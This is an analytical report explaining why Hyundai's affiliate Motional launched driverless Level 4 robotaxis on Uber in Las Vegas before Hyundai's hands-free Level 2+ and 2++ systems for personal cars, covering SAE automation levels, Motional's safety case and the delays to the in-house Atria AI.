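# Why Hyundai's Level 4 robotaxis reached US streets before its Level 2++ personal cars

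## The two systems and the levels of driving automation

Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, runs two automated-driving programmes, and the one that sounds more advanced reached the public first. On 2 December 2026 Motional, a US company the group controls, began carrying paying Uber passengers around Las Vegas in electric Ioniq 5 cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars are at Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale that engineers use for driving automation. Hyundai's private customers are still waiting for a lower-level system that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in city traffic while the owner watches the road, ready to step in.

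Hyundai Motor Group gave dates for those cars at a media day in September (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*). Hands-free highway driving, which the industry labels Level 2+, is due in the first half of 2028, and hands-free city driving, or Level 2++, is due in the second half. Both will run on technology from the US chipmaker Nvidia. Hyundai's own system, Atria AI, should bring Level 2++ to mass production in the second half of 2029.

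A visitor to Las Vegas can already pay for a driverless ride, while a Hyundai owner will wait between nineteen months and just over two years for a car that needs constant supervision in the city. A car that runs on Hyundai's own software will take about a year more. In The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026), experts point out that Level 4 is not necessarily the harder technology. They are right, with a qualification that depends on what the levels measure.

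### The companies

Hyundai Motor Group makes cars under the Hyundai, Kia and Genesis brands. Hyundai Motor and its affiliate Kia are together the world's third-largest carmaker, selling more than 7 million vehicles a year (Jin, 2026, *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029*).

The group founded Boston-based Motional in 2020 as a joint venture with Aptiv, a car parts supplier, to develop driverless cars. The Korean press still calls it a joint venture, but Hyundai Motor now owns the majority, as Marchese (2026) noted in March in *Uber Adds Motional Robotaxis in Las Vegas, Full Driverless Coming Late 2026*. Passengers order the cars through the ride-hailing app Uber.

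The software for the cars that Hyundai and Kia sell to private buyers comes from elsewhere in the group. 42dot, a software subsidiary in Seongnam, near Seoul, develops Atria AI with the group's Advanced Vehicle Platform (AVP) Division. Park Min-woo, who joined from Nvidia in January 2026, runs both 42dot and the division. Nvidia makes the chips and computers on which many AI systems run, and it also sells carmakers a driving platform with software. According to Nvidia's partnership page, *Hyundai Motor Group*, Nvidia supplies Hyundai and Kia for systems at Level 2 and above and works with Motional on Level 4 robotaxis.

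The robotaxi and the personal car therefore share a parent company and a supplier, but have separate developers on different continents. Headlines may credit "Hyundai" with Level 4, but the engineers responsible for delivering its Level 2++ car to customers are mostly not the ones who achieved it.

### Six levels and three questions

The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which engineers usually cite by its number, J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the document in 2014 and published the current edition in April 2021.

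The definitions of the levels rely mainly on two terms. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. It excludes deciding where and when to travel, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving. "Fallback" is the response required when the system fails in a way that affects the driving, or when the car reaches the limit of the conditions its makers intended for it. Under an earlier edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a person or the system must then either continue driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice often means stopping in a safe place.

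With those terms, three plain questions are enough to tell the levels apart.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over when something fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human does one, system the other | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human |
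| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System, within set limits | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, within set limits | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The biggest change in the table is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the car. At Level 2 the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but SAE still counts the human as the driver because the driving task includes watching the road and responding. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam assistant, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance on a crowded freeway. The driver must monitor the surroundings throughout and be ready to take control, with or without a warning.

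At Level 3, the system does all the driving and the human may stop watching, but must respond when prompted to intervene. SAE allows this because driving and fallback are separate abilities. A system can be good enough to drive a whole stretch of motorway and still be unable to handle some of its own failures. Hyundai is considering Level 3 for its personal cars, but Jin records that Park gave reporters no date for it in September.

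At Level 4, no human has to be ready to take over. If a sensor fails or the road ahead is flooded, the system has to handle the problem itself, at least by bringing the car to a safe stop. The driver's seat can be empty only at Level 4 and above, and the product Motional is selling is a taxi with no one in that seat.

The standard assigns a level to a driving feature while it is running, not to the car as a whole. The same vehicle could offer a Level 4 feature on one road and a Level 2 feature on the next. This matters for Hyundai's case because "Ioniq 5" is the name of both a robotaxi in Las Vegas and a family car sold in showrooms. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count toward a level because it intervenes only briefly and then leaves the driver to carry on, so a car with many such devices can still be at Level 0.

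The levels describe the roles that the designers intended for the system and the human, regardless of what happens on the road. In SAE's example, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, a car that crosses a city fifty times without needing its owner's help is still at Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it on the assumption that the owner is watching. Passing a road test would not raise its level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer decides the system has to do and what it leaves to the human.

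### What the plus signs mean

SAE defines no Level 2+ or Level 2++. The car industry coined these labels to distinguish newer, more capable driver-assistance systems from simple lane-keeping with cruise control, since all of them are Level 2.

Sources use the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" inconsistently. Lee defines them by where drivers may take their hands off the wheel, which is on highways at Level 2+ and also on urban roads at Level 2++. Jin defines them by the type of road alone, with Level 2+ for highways and Level 2++ for more complex urban driving, and compares Level 2++ to Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In December Lee (2026), in *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future*, put all of the Nvidia-based cars due in 2028 under "Level 2+", although the roadmap includes Level 2++ cars among them. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because newspapers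 and carmakers apply it to both supervised and driverless cars, while SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5.

No one disputes that a car at Level 2+ or 2++ requires a driver who supervises. Each plus sign extends where the system works, and usually what the driver's hands may do, but the driver must still pay attention, even when driving hands-free. Both labels therefore belong in the Level 2 row of the table above.

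### The operating domain

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains SAE's term "operational design domain" as when and where a feature is designed to work. This domain, called the "operating domain" here, can include particular streets, types of road, a range of speeds, hours of the day and kinds of weather.

The domain is independent of the level, except at Level 5, where by definition it has no limits beyond those of a human driver. This is the main reason the level numbers are a poor guide to how hard a system is to build. For example, a shuttle that drives around one car park at walking pace, only on dry days, and stops whenever anything is in its way would be Level 4 if nobody had to watch it. A system that can drive a car across central Seoul on a wet night, but makes a bad mistake every few weeks that the driver has to catch, would be Level 2, although it is surely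 harder to build than the shuttle.

Within the same domain, however, a higher level of automation is harder to achieve. On the same streets, at the same speeds and in the same weather, a Level 4 system must do everything a Level 2 system does, and must also detect its own mistakes and handle its own failures without human help. The experts' answer needs this qualification. When the domains differ, the level numbers alone don't show which system is harder to build. The levels also don't imply an order in which products should reach the market, so a Level 4 service can arrive before a Level 2 one without contradicting the classification.

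Hyundai's two systems differ in where they have to work and whether a human driver can take over. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that Motional's cars serve the Strip, the downtown area and other busy spots in the city. Driving on these crowded streets isn't easy, but Motional could choose them, study them for years, and turn down any trip that leads outside them. A carmaker can't control where its customers drive. Hyundai and Kia sell in about 190 countries, and somebody who pays for city driving will expect it to work in more than one city. But a Level 2++ car has a human in the driver's seat, who takes over when the car comes to a junction it can't handle or the end of its operating domain. A robotaxi has to handle the situation itself or stop.

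The Korea Daily includes legal liability among the differences between the levels. In practice, liability does tend to shift with the level, but J3016 is a technical classification, and local law, not J3016, determines who pays after a crash.

### Two separate questions

Hyundai's order of release raises two questions that are often treated as one. One is why a working robotaxi does not yield a system for personal cars. If Motional's software can drive the Strip with nobody aboard, why can't Hyundai put it into an ordinary Ioniq 5, tell the owner to keep watching, and call the result Level 2++? The possible answers concern how the two products differ in responsibility for the driving, size of the operating domain, sensor cost, software design and training data. Any company that tried the same transfer would have to deal with these differences.

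The other question is why Hyundai's personal-car system is late. Lee points out in the December article that Tesla and the Chinese carmakers BYD and XPeng already sell driver-assistance systems and collect data from the cars on the road. Nam reports that Chung Euisun, who chairs the group, conceded the day after the Las Vegas launch that "we are lagging behind" Tesla and the Chinese in self-driving. The general differences between Level 4 and Level 2++ don't explain the delay, because they are the same for Tesla as for Hyundai. A company without a robotaxi could be just as late, or could be early. The causes must lie in Hyundai's own decisions and organisation, or in the conditions it works under in Korea.

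The delay to Atria AI, Hyundai's in-house system, explains why its customers will wait until 2028 or 2029 for something Tesla's already have, but it cannot explain why the driverless car came first. Hyundai first planned to launch the system in late 2027, according to Jin, and has since moved it back by two years. Had Hyundai kept to the first date, the robotaxi would still have arrived about a year earlier than the system. Motional has also repeatedly postponed its commercial service since 2024, so without delays on either side the robotaxi's lead would probably have been longer than that.

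## How Motional's Ioniq 5 came to run without a driver

Motional's robotaxi was late too. In 2022 the company told the public to expect driverless rides in 2023, but it did not begin selling them until 2 December 2026, almost three years after that deadline. In between, it lost one of its two backers, cut about 40% of its staff and rebuilt its driving software.

### Promises for 2023

Motional was a new company in 2020, but its engineers had already worked on self-driving cars at nuTonomy and Ottomatika, two of the field's earliest start-ups, which grew out of MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. According to Motional's *Press Kit*, Aptiv bought both and later spun them out into Motional, its joint venture with Hyundai. The team was already carrying passengers in Las Vegas through the ride-hailing company Lyft. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) reports more than 100,000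 riders on that service between 2018 and 2023.

In February 2021 Motional began testing cars on the road with no one in the driver's seat. FreightWaves' *Motional moves to driverless vehicle testing* reported that the company had secured an endorsement from TÜV SÜD, a German firm that inspects and certifies technical products. By then Motional also planned to launch driverless rides with Lyft in several cities in 2023, according to AutoVision News' *Motional Goes Fully Driverless Following Inaugural Testing In Las Vegas*.

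Uber's customers could first hail a Motional Ioniq 5 in December 2022, in Las Vegas, with an operator behind the wheel. Motional (2022) presented this as groundwork for a driverless version, which it aimed to open to the public in 2023. Motional and Uber had recently signed a ten-year agreement covering rides and deliveries.

Neither driverless service opened that year. Motional came closest with a set of trips on the Uber network in Las Vegas for riders it had selected in advance. Its self-assessment describes these as fully driverless, without an operator "in the left seat", though an employee may have sat elsewhere in the car. Motional was therefore carrying some passengers with nobody in the driver's seat by 2023, but it took three more years to offer such rides to everyone.

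### The crisis of 2024

Aptiv stopped funding Motional in early 2024. Motional halted its commercial operations and cut roughly 40% of its workforce, and The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026) describes it as fighting for its survival. Hyundai invested another $1 billion and took majority ownership that year, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a digest of press reports.

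Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, gives a different reason for the halt. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her as saying that the company had a safe driverless system in 2024, but not an affordable one that could "generalize and scale globally". She says Motional paused to build one using recent advances in AI.

This is a chief executive's account, given two years after the event, and a company that has just lost a backer has to cut spending whatever it thinks of its software. The two explanations could both be true, since a parts supplier might well tire of funding a system that costs too much and needs new work in every city. If Major is right, the car could already drive itself safely in Las Vegas in 2024, but it was too expensive and too hard to extend to other cities. No outsider has confirmed that it was safe, although the 2023 trips give the claim some support.

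The robotaxi on the Las Vegas Strip today depends on Hyundai's 2024 decision to keep backing Motional when Aptiv pulled out. If Hyundai had left too, Motional might not have survived, and Hyundai would have been without a driverless car as well as late with its Level 2++ personal cars.

During the pause, Motional rebuilt its driving software around machine learning, which it calls an "AI-first" approach. In January 2026, Hyundai's *How Motional’s Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* described the move to an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to go from sensor data to a driving path. It also gave a new timeline, with driverless service in Las Vegas by the end of the year.

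Employees rode first, in an area that included the Strip and the pick-up zones outside its hotels and casinos. The public followed on 13 March, with an operator at the wheel to watch the road. Major (2026), in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, described this supervised phase as a way to gather customer feedback. On 2 December, four weeks before the deadline, the cars began carrying passengers without an operator. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) calls this the first time the two companies had offered Uber passengers a ride with nobody behind the wheel. That is true for the general public, but selected riders were offered such rides in 2023.

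### A trip from start to finish

Motional has no passenger app, so riders book every trip through Uber. When a rider requests an UberX, an Uber Comfort, or the electric version of either, the app may offer a robotaxi at the same fare. The rider can decline it and take a car with a human driver. Riders can also choose a preference for robotaxis in the app's settings, which Nam notes makes a match more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

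The car then drives to a pick-up point, which on the Strip is a designated place such as the ride-hailing zone of a big casino hotel. The rider unlocks the car with the Uber app and gets in. According to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, a recorded voice explains how to buckle up, and the rider starts the trip on a phone or on a touchscreen in the car, in English, Spanish, French or Korean. The car checks seat belts and doors before and during the ride. The main screen shows the route, along with the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals and construction cones that the sensors have picked up.

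While the car drives, its software continuously repeats the same cycle. It combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. A stored map of lanes, traffic controls and pedestrian infrastructure helps it locate the car precisely. The software then predicts what each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian is likely to do, plans a path, and sends electronic commands to the steering, brakes and motor. An emergency-braking system with its own sensors and hardware runs alongside in case the main system fails to react to something ahead.

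When a situation is ambiguous to the software, a trained remote assistance agent connects to the car. Motional says such situations are a "small subset" of what its cars encounter but doesn't give a number. The agent sees live information about the car's status and suggests what to do, such as avoiding a particular road, but can't steer or drive the car remotely. According to Motional's *Safety Drives Us*, the car's own system evaluates each suggestion and can request a different one if it rates the first as unsafe.

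If a car encounters something outside its operating domain, a remote agent can trigger a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a safe stop. The car can also start this manoeuvre itself. The claim that "remote staff never take control" is therefore accurate only for steering and driving.

A remote agent cannot replace the supervising owner of a Level 2++ car, because the agent mostly helps after the software has recognised that it needs help. If the software misreads a scene without detecting the error, nobody in the robotaxi is watching for it. Motional says that remote assistance is not meant as a failsafe.

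### When the car can't go on

Two controllers monitor the car's health, and software on the main computer, the controllers and the vehicle itself collects fault reports. Depending on how serious the fault is, the response ranges from a controlled stop at a place that suits the road to braking as hard as the car can. The Ioniq 5 robotaxi has duplicate braking, steering, computing and power systems, so it should still be able to stop this way if one of them fails.

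Passengers can also cause a stop by opening a door while the car is moving or by tampering with the controls. After a crash or a serious fault, the car won't drive itself again until Motional has reviewed and cleared it, so a field team may have to recover it. Until the team arrives, a robotaxi stopped in traffic on the Strip is a nuisance and possibly a hazard.

Motional can also ground one car, part of the fleet or all of it. Its policy lists severe weather, poor connections, road incidents and suspected software faults among the possible reasons, and the cars return to service only after the company has dealt with the cause. Motional can do this because it runs every car itself, whereas a manufacturer that has sold its cars to the public can at most switch a feature off.

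### The limits at launch

The driverless service covers designated pick-up points on the Strip, in the Downtown district and at Town Square, a shopping centre near the airport. It doesn't serve the airport or use highways, according to *Motional Goes Fully Driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (Faisal, 2026) and AiSeek. The cars take passengers from noon to 10 p.m.

The robotaxi's lead over Hyundai's personal cars is smaller than you would expect from their automation levels. It can drive itself in part of one city, but for now it is banned from highways, where Hyundai's private customers will first drive hands-free.

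Las Vegas is also a good place to start. Hyundai Motor Group cites the city's relatively friendly policy towards autonomous driving, its stable weather and its roughly 40 million visitors a year. TechSpot adds that a robotaxi recovers its high cost faster if it works almost around the clock, which is easier in a city where visitors fill the streets at all hours. Motional loses much of that advantage for now because its service runs only ten hours a day. It also competes with Amazon's Zoox, which began charging for rides in the city in August, and with Waymo, the market leader, which followed in September.

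AiSeek puts the number of Motional robotaxis available in the Uber app at fewer than two dozen, and Dnistran writes of "a handful". A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company was aiming for hundreds of robotaxis in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of 2026, but that total includes cars for testing and development. Motional does research in Pittsburgh and has no clear date for driverless rides there.

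Motional's best-known figure, more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, also needs to be read carefully. It covers driving since 2022 and includes miles with an operator in the driver's seat who could intervene. Motional hasn't disclosed how many of the miles its cars drove without an operator aboard. Some of the total must also come from older software, since the company rebuilt its system after the 2024 halt. Even without these complications, how much a million miles could prove depends on how rare serious crashes are.

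Motional's other totals also mix different things. It reports more than 2.6 million miles of supervised driving on public roads across all its test sites. Its self-assessment, from earlier in the year, lists more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", which doesn't rule out collisions that other people caused. The same document lists 130,000 "rides and deliveries" on partner networks, while Motional (2026), in its March announcement with Uber, called all of them rides.

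### The safety case

Motional needed a way to decide whether the cars were safe enough to run without operators. It used a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use and setting. Motional's safety case covered driverless ride-hailing in Las Vegas. The company based it mainly on UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, and borrowed methods from other standards for issues such as component failures and cybersecurity.

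The top claim is that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Motional supports it with claims about three areas:

- **The organisation.** Motional has to show that it finds and manages risks in its daily operations. Staff training, internal audits and a "Red Button" that lets any employee call for a halt all count towards this.
- **The hardware and software.** No single failure should create an unreasonable risk. The duplicate brakes, steering and power supplies belong here, as does the car's ability to stop safely after a fault.
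- **The driving.** Within its operating domain, the car should drive at least as well as a competent human. Engineers test this in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and compare the results with data from expert drivers and with general crash statistics.

Motional sets criteria that the evidence for each claim has to meet. Every major software release, for example, goes through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving. Some simulations use invented scenes, and others replay events that cars recorded on the road, to show how the new software would have responded. The final decision to go driverless lay with Motional's Safety Review Board, a group of leaders from across the company.

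Motional's *Put to the Test* reports that TÜV SÜD, Hyundai Motor Group and Uber also reviewed the company's work before the launch. Uber checked the safety case against its own guidelines, a step it requires before any driverless car can join its network.

According to Motional, TÜV SÜD assessed the company's safety case programme, its process for developing and maintaining arguments that its vehicles are safe, and confirmed that it conforms to a "best practice" document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. TÜV SÜD also assessed the structure of the driverless safety case and reviewed the supporting evidence against set criteria. It concluded overall, in Motional's words, that the structure "aligns with relevant industry best practices".

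These findings are about how Motional builds its argument. Motional doesn't report that TÜV SÜD certified the cars as safe or found that they crash less often than human drivers. Waymo (2025) describes a TÜV SÜD audit against the same AVSC document, which gives an idea of what such work involves. The auditors reviewed policy documents covering everything from how claims are written to how the whole process is managed, and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. An audit like this can catch sloppy methods that lead a company to fool itself, a real danger when the same people build and judge a system, but it doesn't measure how likely the car is to crash.

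Some reviewers are also less independent than others. Hyundai owns most of Motional, and Uber sells the rides. Motional takes part in the AVSC's work, and Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) mentions Uber's active role in the group since 2023, so the companies under review belong to the group that writes the standards they are judged by. TÜV SÜD has no share in the service, although it has worked with Motional since the first driverless tests.

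The safety case is valid only for the use it describes. Motional has to review it whenever the software, hardware or service area changes, so adding the airport or the highways would require a review. Putting the same software in a family car, with an untrained owner behind the wheel and no fleet staff in support, would change nearly every part of the safety case.

### What growth depends on

Motional plans to expand in Las Vegas in 2027, but Major has declined to say which cities will come next. According to AiSeek, the company says rapid growth depends on cheaper sensors and computing and on a next-generation vehicle platform, which it expects to develop with Hyundai. Permits already granted allow up to 7,000 robotaxis, from all operators combined, in the county around Las Vegas over the next twelve months, so permits aren't the obstacle.

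Major thinks the whole industry has yet to work out how to run a Level 4 service profitably. So the affordable system she found lacking in 2024 was still at least partly lacking when the driverless service opened. Motional could open anyway because two dozen cars can lose money on every ride without much harm to a group of Hyundai's size, whereas Hyundai can't sell hundreds of thousands of family cars at a loss.

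## Why Hyundai's personal-car system slipped

Hyundai's in-house driving system for personal cars is two years behind its first deadline. The delay is harder to measure than Motional's because Hyundai has changed the product along with the date. In 2025 it promised Level 2+, and it now plans Level 2++, which adds driving on city streets.

### What Hyundai promised in 2025

The original date comes from Pleos 25, a software developer conference in Seoul on 28 March 2025, where Hyundai Motor Group (2025) introduced Pleos as its car software brand. The keynote speaker, Song Chang-hyeon, then headed both the AVP Division and 42dot, as Park Min-woo does now. Song aimed to bring Level 2+ features to the group's cars by the end of 2027, according to LatestLY's *Hyundai Motor Group Plans To Implement Advanced Autonomous Driving Technology*, which relies on the Yonhap news agency. Just Auto and S&P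 Global's *Hyundai Pleos Software Launch Shifts Mobility Game* (2025) also give the level as 2+.

In July 2025 Hyundai was more specific. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai to Mass-Produce Vehicle Integrating Autonomous Driving and SDV Technologies by 2028* reports that a Level 2+ car with Atria AI was due in the fourth quarter of 2027. The newspaper expected Atria to overtake vehicles parked on the shoulder. That sounds more like street driving than highway driving, so the 2025 plan may have included some city driving. But all four accounts describe the system as Level 2+, not Level 2++.

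Hyundai's delay therefore depends on what you count. Atria's debut has slipped by about two years, although it should now arrive with more abilities. Cars with Nvidia's software should offer hands-free highway driving in the first half of 2028, at most nine months later than Hyundai first promised. The 2025 accounts give no date for hands-free city driving, so Hyundai is late there only compared with Tesla and the Chinese carmakers.

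Hyundai earlier aimed for a higher level of automation on fewer roads. In 2023 Kia planned to sell its EV9 with Highway Driving Pilot, a Level 3 system that would have let drivers stop watching the road on highways, but it then postponed the system. In September 2026 Park still gave no date for Level 3.

*자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), a plan from South Korea's transport ministry (국토교통부), lists the world's first Level 3 safety standards among the country's achievements, so a lack of Korean safety rules for Level 3 can't explain that postponement. Hyundai's plans with set dates have since shifted to a lower level of automation and a larger operating domain.

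### The roadmap of September 2026

Park presented the new dates on 11 September 2026 at a media day at 42dot's headquarters. Hyundai calls the plan "two-track" because the group will sell cars with Nvidia's driving software while 42dot and the AVP Division finish their own.

| Announced | Driving software | Level | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Atria AI | 2+ | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Nvidia | 2+ | First half of 2028 |
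| September 2026 | Nvidia | 2++ | Second half of 2028 |
| September 2026 | Atria AI | 2++ | Second half of 2029 |

Articles from December give the same years, so the setbacks of that month aren't a further change to the roadmap.

Hyundai's engineers have until early 2028 to integrate Nvidia's driving system into the company's cars. According to 김 (2026), in *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전*, Hyundai will build Nvidia's computers and driving software into its own software-defined vehicle. In such a car, software controls most functions, and the manufacturer can update them after the sale.

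For Atria, Park described a sequence of work that 최 (2026), in *자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*, sets out year by year:

- **Until the end of 2027**, engineers improve the functions for driving, parking and active safety, such as emergency braking.
- **In 2028**, they collect data on "edge cases", the rare or confusing situations that driving software handles worst, and use it to make the system safer.
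- **In 2029**, they prepare for safety certification abroad, including in North America and Europe.

This schedule has little slack. If the last year is for certification, Atria has to be nearly complete by the end of 2028. The first cars with Nvidia's software reach customers in the same year that is set aside for edge cases, and Park intends to train Atria on data from those cars. A delay to the Nvidia cars could therefore delay Atria too.

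### Park's explanation

Park told reporters that Hyundai could have released Atria sooner if it had put everything into it. But he feared that a rushed launch would have produced a half-finished Level 2++ system, further from the one Hyundai ultimately wants, which he calls its "North Star". He also warned that customers disappointed by poorly tested technology don't easily trust a company again.

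Park's other reason was staff burnout, which he called the biggest failure he had seen at Tesla and Nvidia, where he worked before joining Hyundai. He said people there burned out while hurrying to finish whatever was in front of them. With Nvidia's software in the cars from 2028, Hyundai could concentrate its own engineers on Atria. Park said this decision led to the date of the second half of 2029.

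This plan makes sense for the next three years because it gives Hyundai a Level 2++ car to sell in 2028, and 42dot doesn't have to support an early version of Atria on the road while it builds a better one. 최 reports that development continues around the clock, with teams in Korea and the United States handing work to each other.

It is a weaker explanation of why Hyundai is late. If an all-out effort would have produced only a half-finished system, then Atria was already behind, and Park was choosing between a late product and a poor one. Tesla was selling a city-driving system at the time. Park may well have chosen correctly, but that doesn't explain why Hyundai had no better option by 2026.

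The argument about staff is stronger for the highway system promised for 2027, since a highway version of Atria would also have needed engineers to test, certify and maintain it. The fear of a half-finished Level 2++ does not explain what happened to that system either, because it was a more limited product that Hyundai could have released first.

Park's remarks earlier in the year seem at odds with a preference for patience. On 24 June, he told a technology fair in Seoul that the industry was past boasting about technical superiority and that companies now competed on how widely and quickly they deployed their technology (설, 2026, *현대차 박민우 "자율주행 예외 데이터, 연간 800만대 양산 체계로 극복*). Two days later, he said at the Busan motor show that development was on target and had met no setbacks (이데일리, 2026, *박민우 현대차 사장 "자율주행 기술 개발 차질없이 진행중*).

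Eleven weeks later, he announced that Atria would arrive in late 2029. In June he may have been measuring progress against a new target that the group had not yet published. If so, his statement was accurate, but anyone who remembered the 2027 date would have misunderstood it. At the media day, Park predicted that cars without self-driving would become hard to sell, possibly within a year or two. That is a good reason to buy software from Nvidia, but it is hard to reconcile with Hyundai taking three more years to develop its own.

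A good demonstration of Atria would be the best evidence for his claim that Hyundai could have gone faster. Hyundai showed videos of an Ioniq 6 test car driving through central Seoul, some of the time with Park aboard. The car slowed for pedestrians, passed vehicles stopped at the roadside, turned left across traffic without a protected signal, and drove in rain and rush-hour congestion. The footage showed no obvious interventions by the person at the wheel.

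However, 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은[현장]* points out that reporters didn't ride in the car and that the company had selected the clips. The videos make it credible that Atria can handle difficult streets at least some of the time, but they can't show how often a driver had to take over on the trips Hyundai left out. That frequency matters most in deciding whether a system is ready for the public.

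### The change from Song to Park

Jin sees the delay as a sign that this kind of software is hard to develop in-house. She also links it to a change of strategy. Song focused on building the software within the group until he left abruptly in December 2025. Park, who arrived the next month, has led the group to work more closely with Nvidia.

At first 42dot insisted that nothing had changed. On 6 December 2025, shortly after Song's resignation, it announced on YouTube that in August 2026 it would unveil an "SDV pace car", the first vehicle to contain all the technology it had developed. The Asia Business Daily's *Roadmap Remains Unshaken Despite Leadership Change* described this as a message that the existing plan would survive his departure. However, the date that moved was the one for mass production, which is a much larger commitment than a date for showing one car.

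Between January and September, the programme got a new president, a new head of development and a new outside supplier of driving software. On 8 January, after Song had left and before Park arrived, Hyundai held a press conference at Motional's technical centre in Las Vegas to present a plan for the AVP Division, 42dot and Motional to work together. *Hyundai Motor Company pushes ahead on autonomous driving* (Kim, 2026) names Yoo Ji-han as head of the group's Autonomous Driving Development Center at the time. By September, Kwon Jeong-hyeon held that post and also led autonomous driving at 42dot.

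Such a turnover could delay a project by itself, since new managers review old decisions and engineers wait to learn which ones still hold. But Atria may already have been in trouble in 2025, which could explain Song's exit, the appointment of an executive from Nvidia, and the later date. Jin doesn't say why Song left, and the order of events fits both explanations.

It is clearer that the change of leadership made the delay easier to admit. Song had announced the 2027 date himself and built his strategy on in-house software. Park had made no such promise, and he knew Nvidia's products from working there. A new head who finds a deadline unrealistic has good reason to reset it in the first year, when people still blame the predecessor.

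### Chung's explanation

Hyundai's chair, Chung Euisun, gave a less flattering explanation than Park. On 3 December 2026, at the opening of an electric-car plant in Ulsan, he said that hardware and software developers had been slow to work together. Lee quotes him as saying the "bottlenecks" were inside the R&D centre. Chung blamed them on different ways of thinking at a traditional carmaker, which he said had taken time to reconcile.

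Any old carmaker could plausibly have this problem. Driving software can choose the right path and still fail if the brakes respond later than the software was designed for, or if a steering controller rejects its command. Software engineers like to change their code every few days, but brake and steering engineers have to freeze their designs long before production because a hardware mistake means a recall.

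The two kinds of work meet, for example, in 42dot's workshop. 최 reports that before a new version of the software goes out on the road, engineers give it a "smoke test", a quick check that the basic functions run. This includes checking that the driving software communicates properly with the car's controllers. If a separate department has to fix every fault in those controllers on its own timetable, each round of testing takes longer.

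Chung's account deserves some weight because he had little to gain by admitting to reporters that his own organisation had slowed the work, when Motional's launch the day before had given him good news to talk about. But he gave no examples or dates. He spoke of the problem mostly in the past tense, as if the group had solved it, and nobody outside Hyundai has shown that it has. Nvidia's software won't remove the difficulty, because the same hardware departments have to connect it to Hyundai's cars.

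Park and Chung are partly explaining different periods. The bottlenecks Chung described could account for Hyundai's lack of a competitive system by 2026, while Park explains how he responded after he arrived. Together, their accounts suggest that the work went slowly and that Park then decided not to rush to finish it. Neither man said how much of the two-year delay came from each cause.

Chung also expects Hyundai to catch up in two to two and a half years, between December 2028 and June 2029. By then, according to Nam, he thinks organisations such as the US road-safety regulator and the research firm J.D. Power will be rating cars on how well they drive themselves, and Hyundai's strength in vehicle safety will help. If the roadmap holds, Hyundais that drive themselves through cities at that point will run Nvidia's software, because Atria isn't due until the second half of 2029.

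Some of the causes lie outside the company. In its plan, the ministry concedes that Korea responded late to the shift towards AI in self-driving and so lacks global competitiveness. Lee puts the country about two years behind China and blames strict regulation and a shortage of real driving data. Financial News reported in 2026 that South Korea's autonomous driving testbed is one-26th the size of the one in Wuhan, China.

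These conditions would have slowed 42dot, which is based near Seoul, more than Motional, which tests in Las Vegas, so they help explain why one part of the group moved ahead of the other. They don't entirely excuse Hyundai, which sells cars worldwide, has a development base in the United States, and could have done more of its testing there.

### The failed test in Gwangju

On 2 December 2026, the day Motional opened its driverless service, Hyundai failed a driving test in Jeonnam-Gwangju Special Metropolitan City, in the south-west of South Korea. The Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute (KATRI), a state body, ran the test. Lee reports that the failure forced Hyundai to postpone its field demonstrations in the city.

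The demonstrations are part of a government project meant to help Korean companies develop end-to-end driving systems on real streets. In April the transport ministry chose Hyundai and two smaller Korean developers, Autonomous A2Z and RideFlux, to take part with a fleet of 200 cars, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor selected for gov't self-driving projects in Gwangju* (2026). Hyundai agreed to supply the vehicles, operate the service platform and test its own software.

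The project was already delayed before the test. In October, 이 (2026), in *반년 늦어진 광주 자율주행 실증도시…피해는 스타트업 ′몫′*, reported that the programme was half a year late because Hyundai was slow to deliver cars. The start-ups had to keep paying engineers and field staff while they waited. This is at least a second case in which Hyundai struggled to get suitable vehicles to software developers, although the late delivery doesn't prove that the bottlenecks Chung described caused it.

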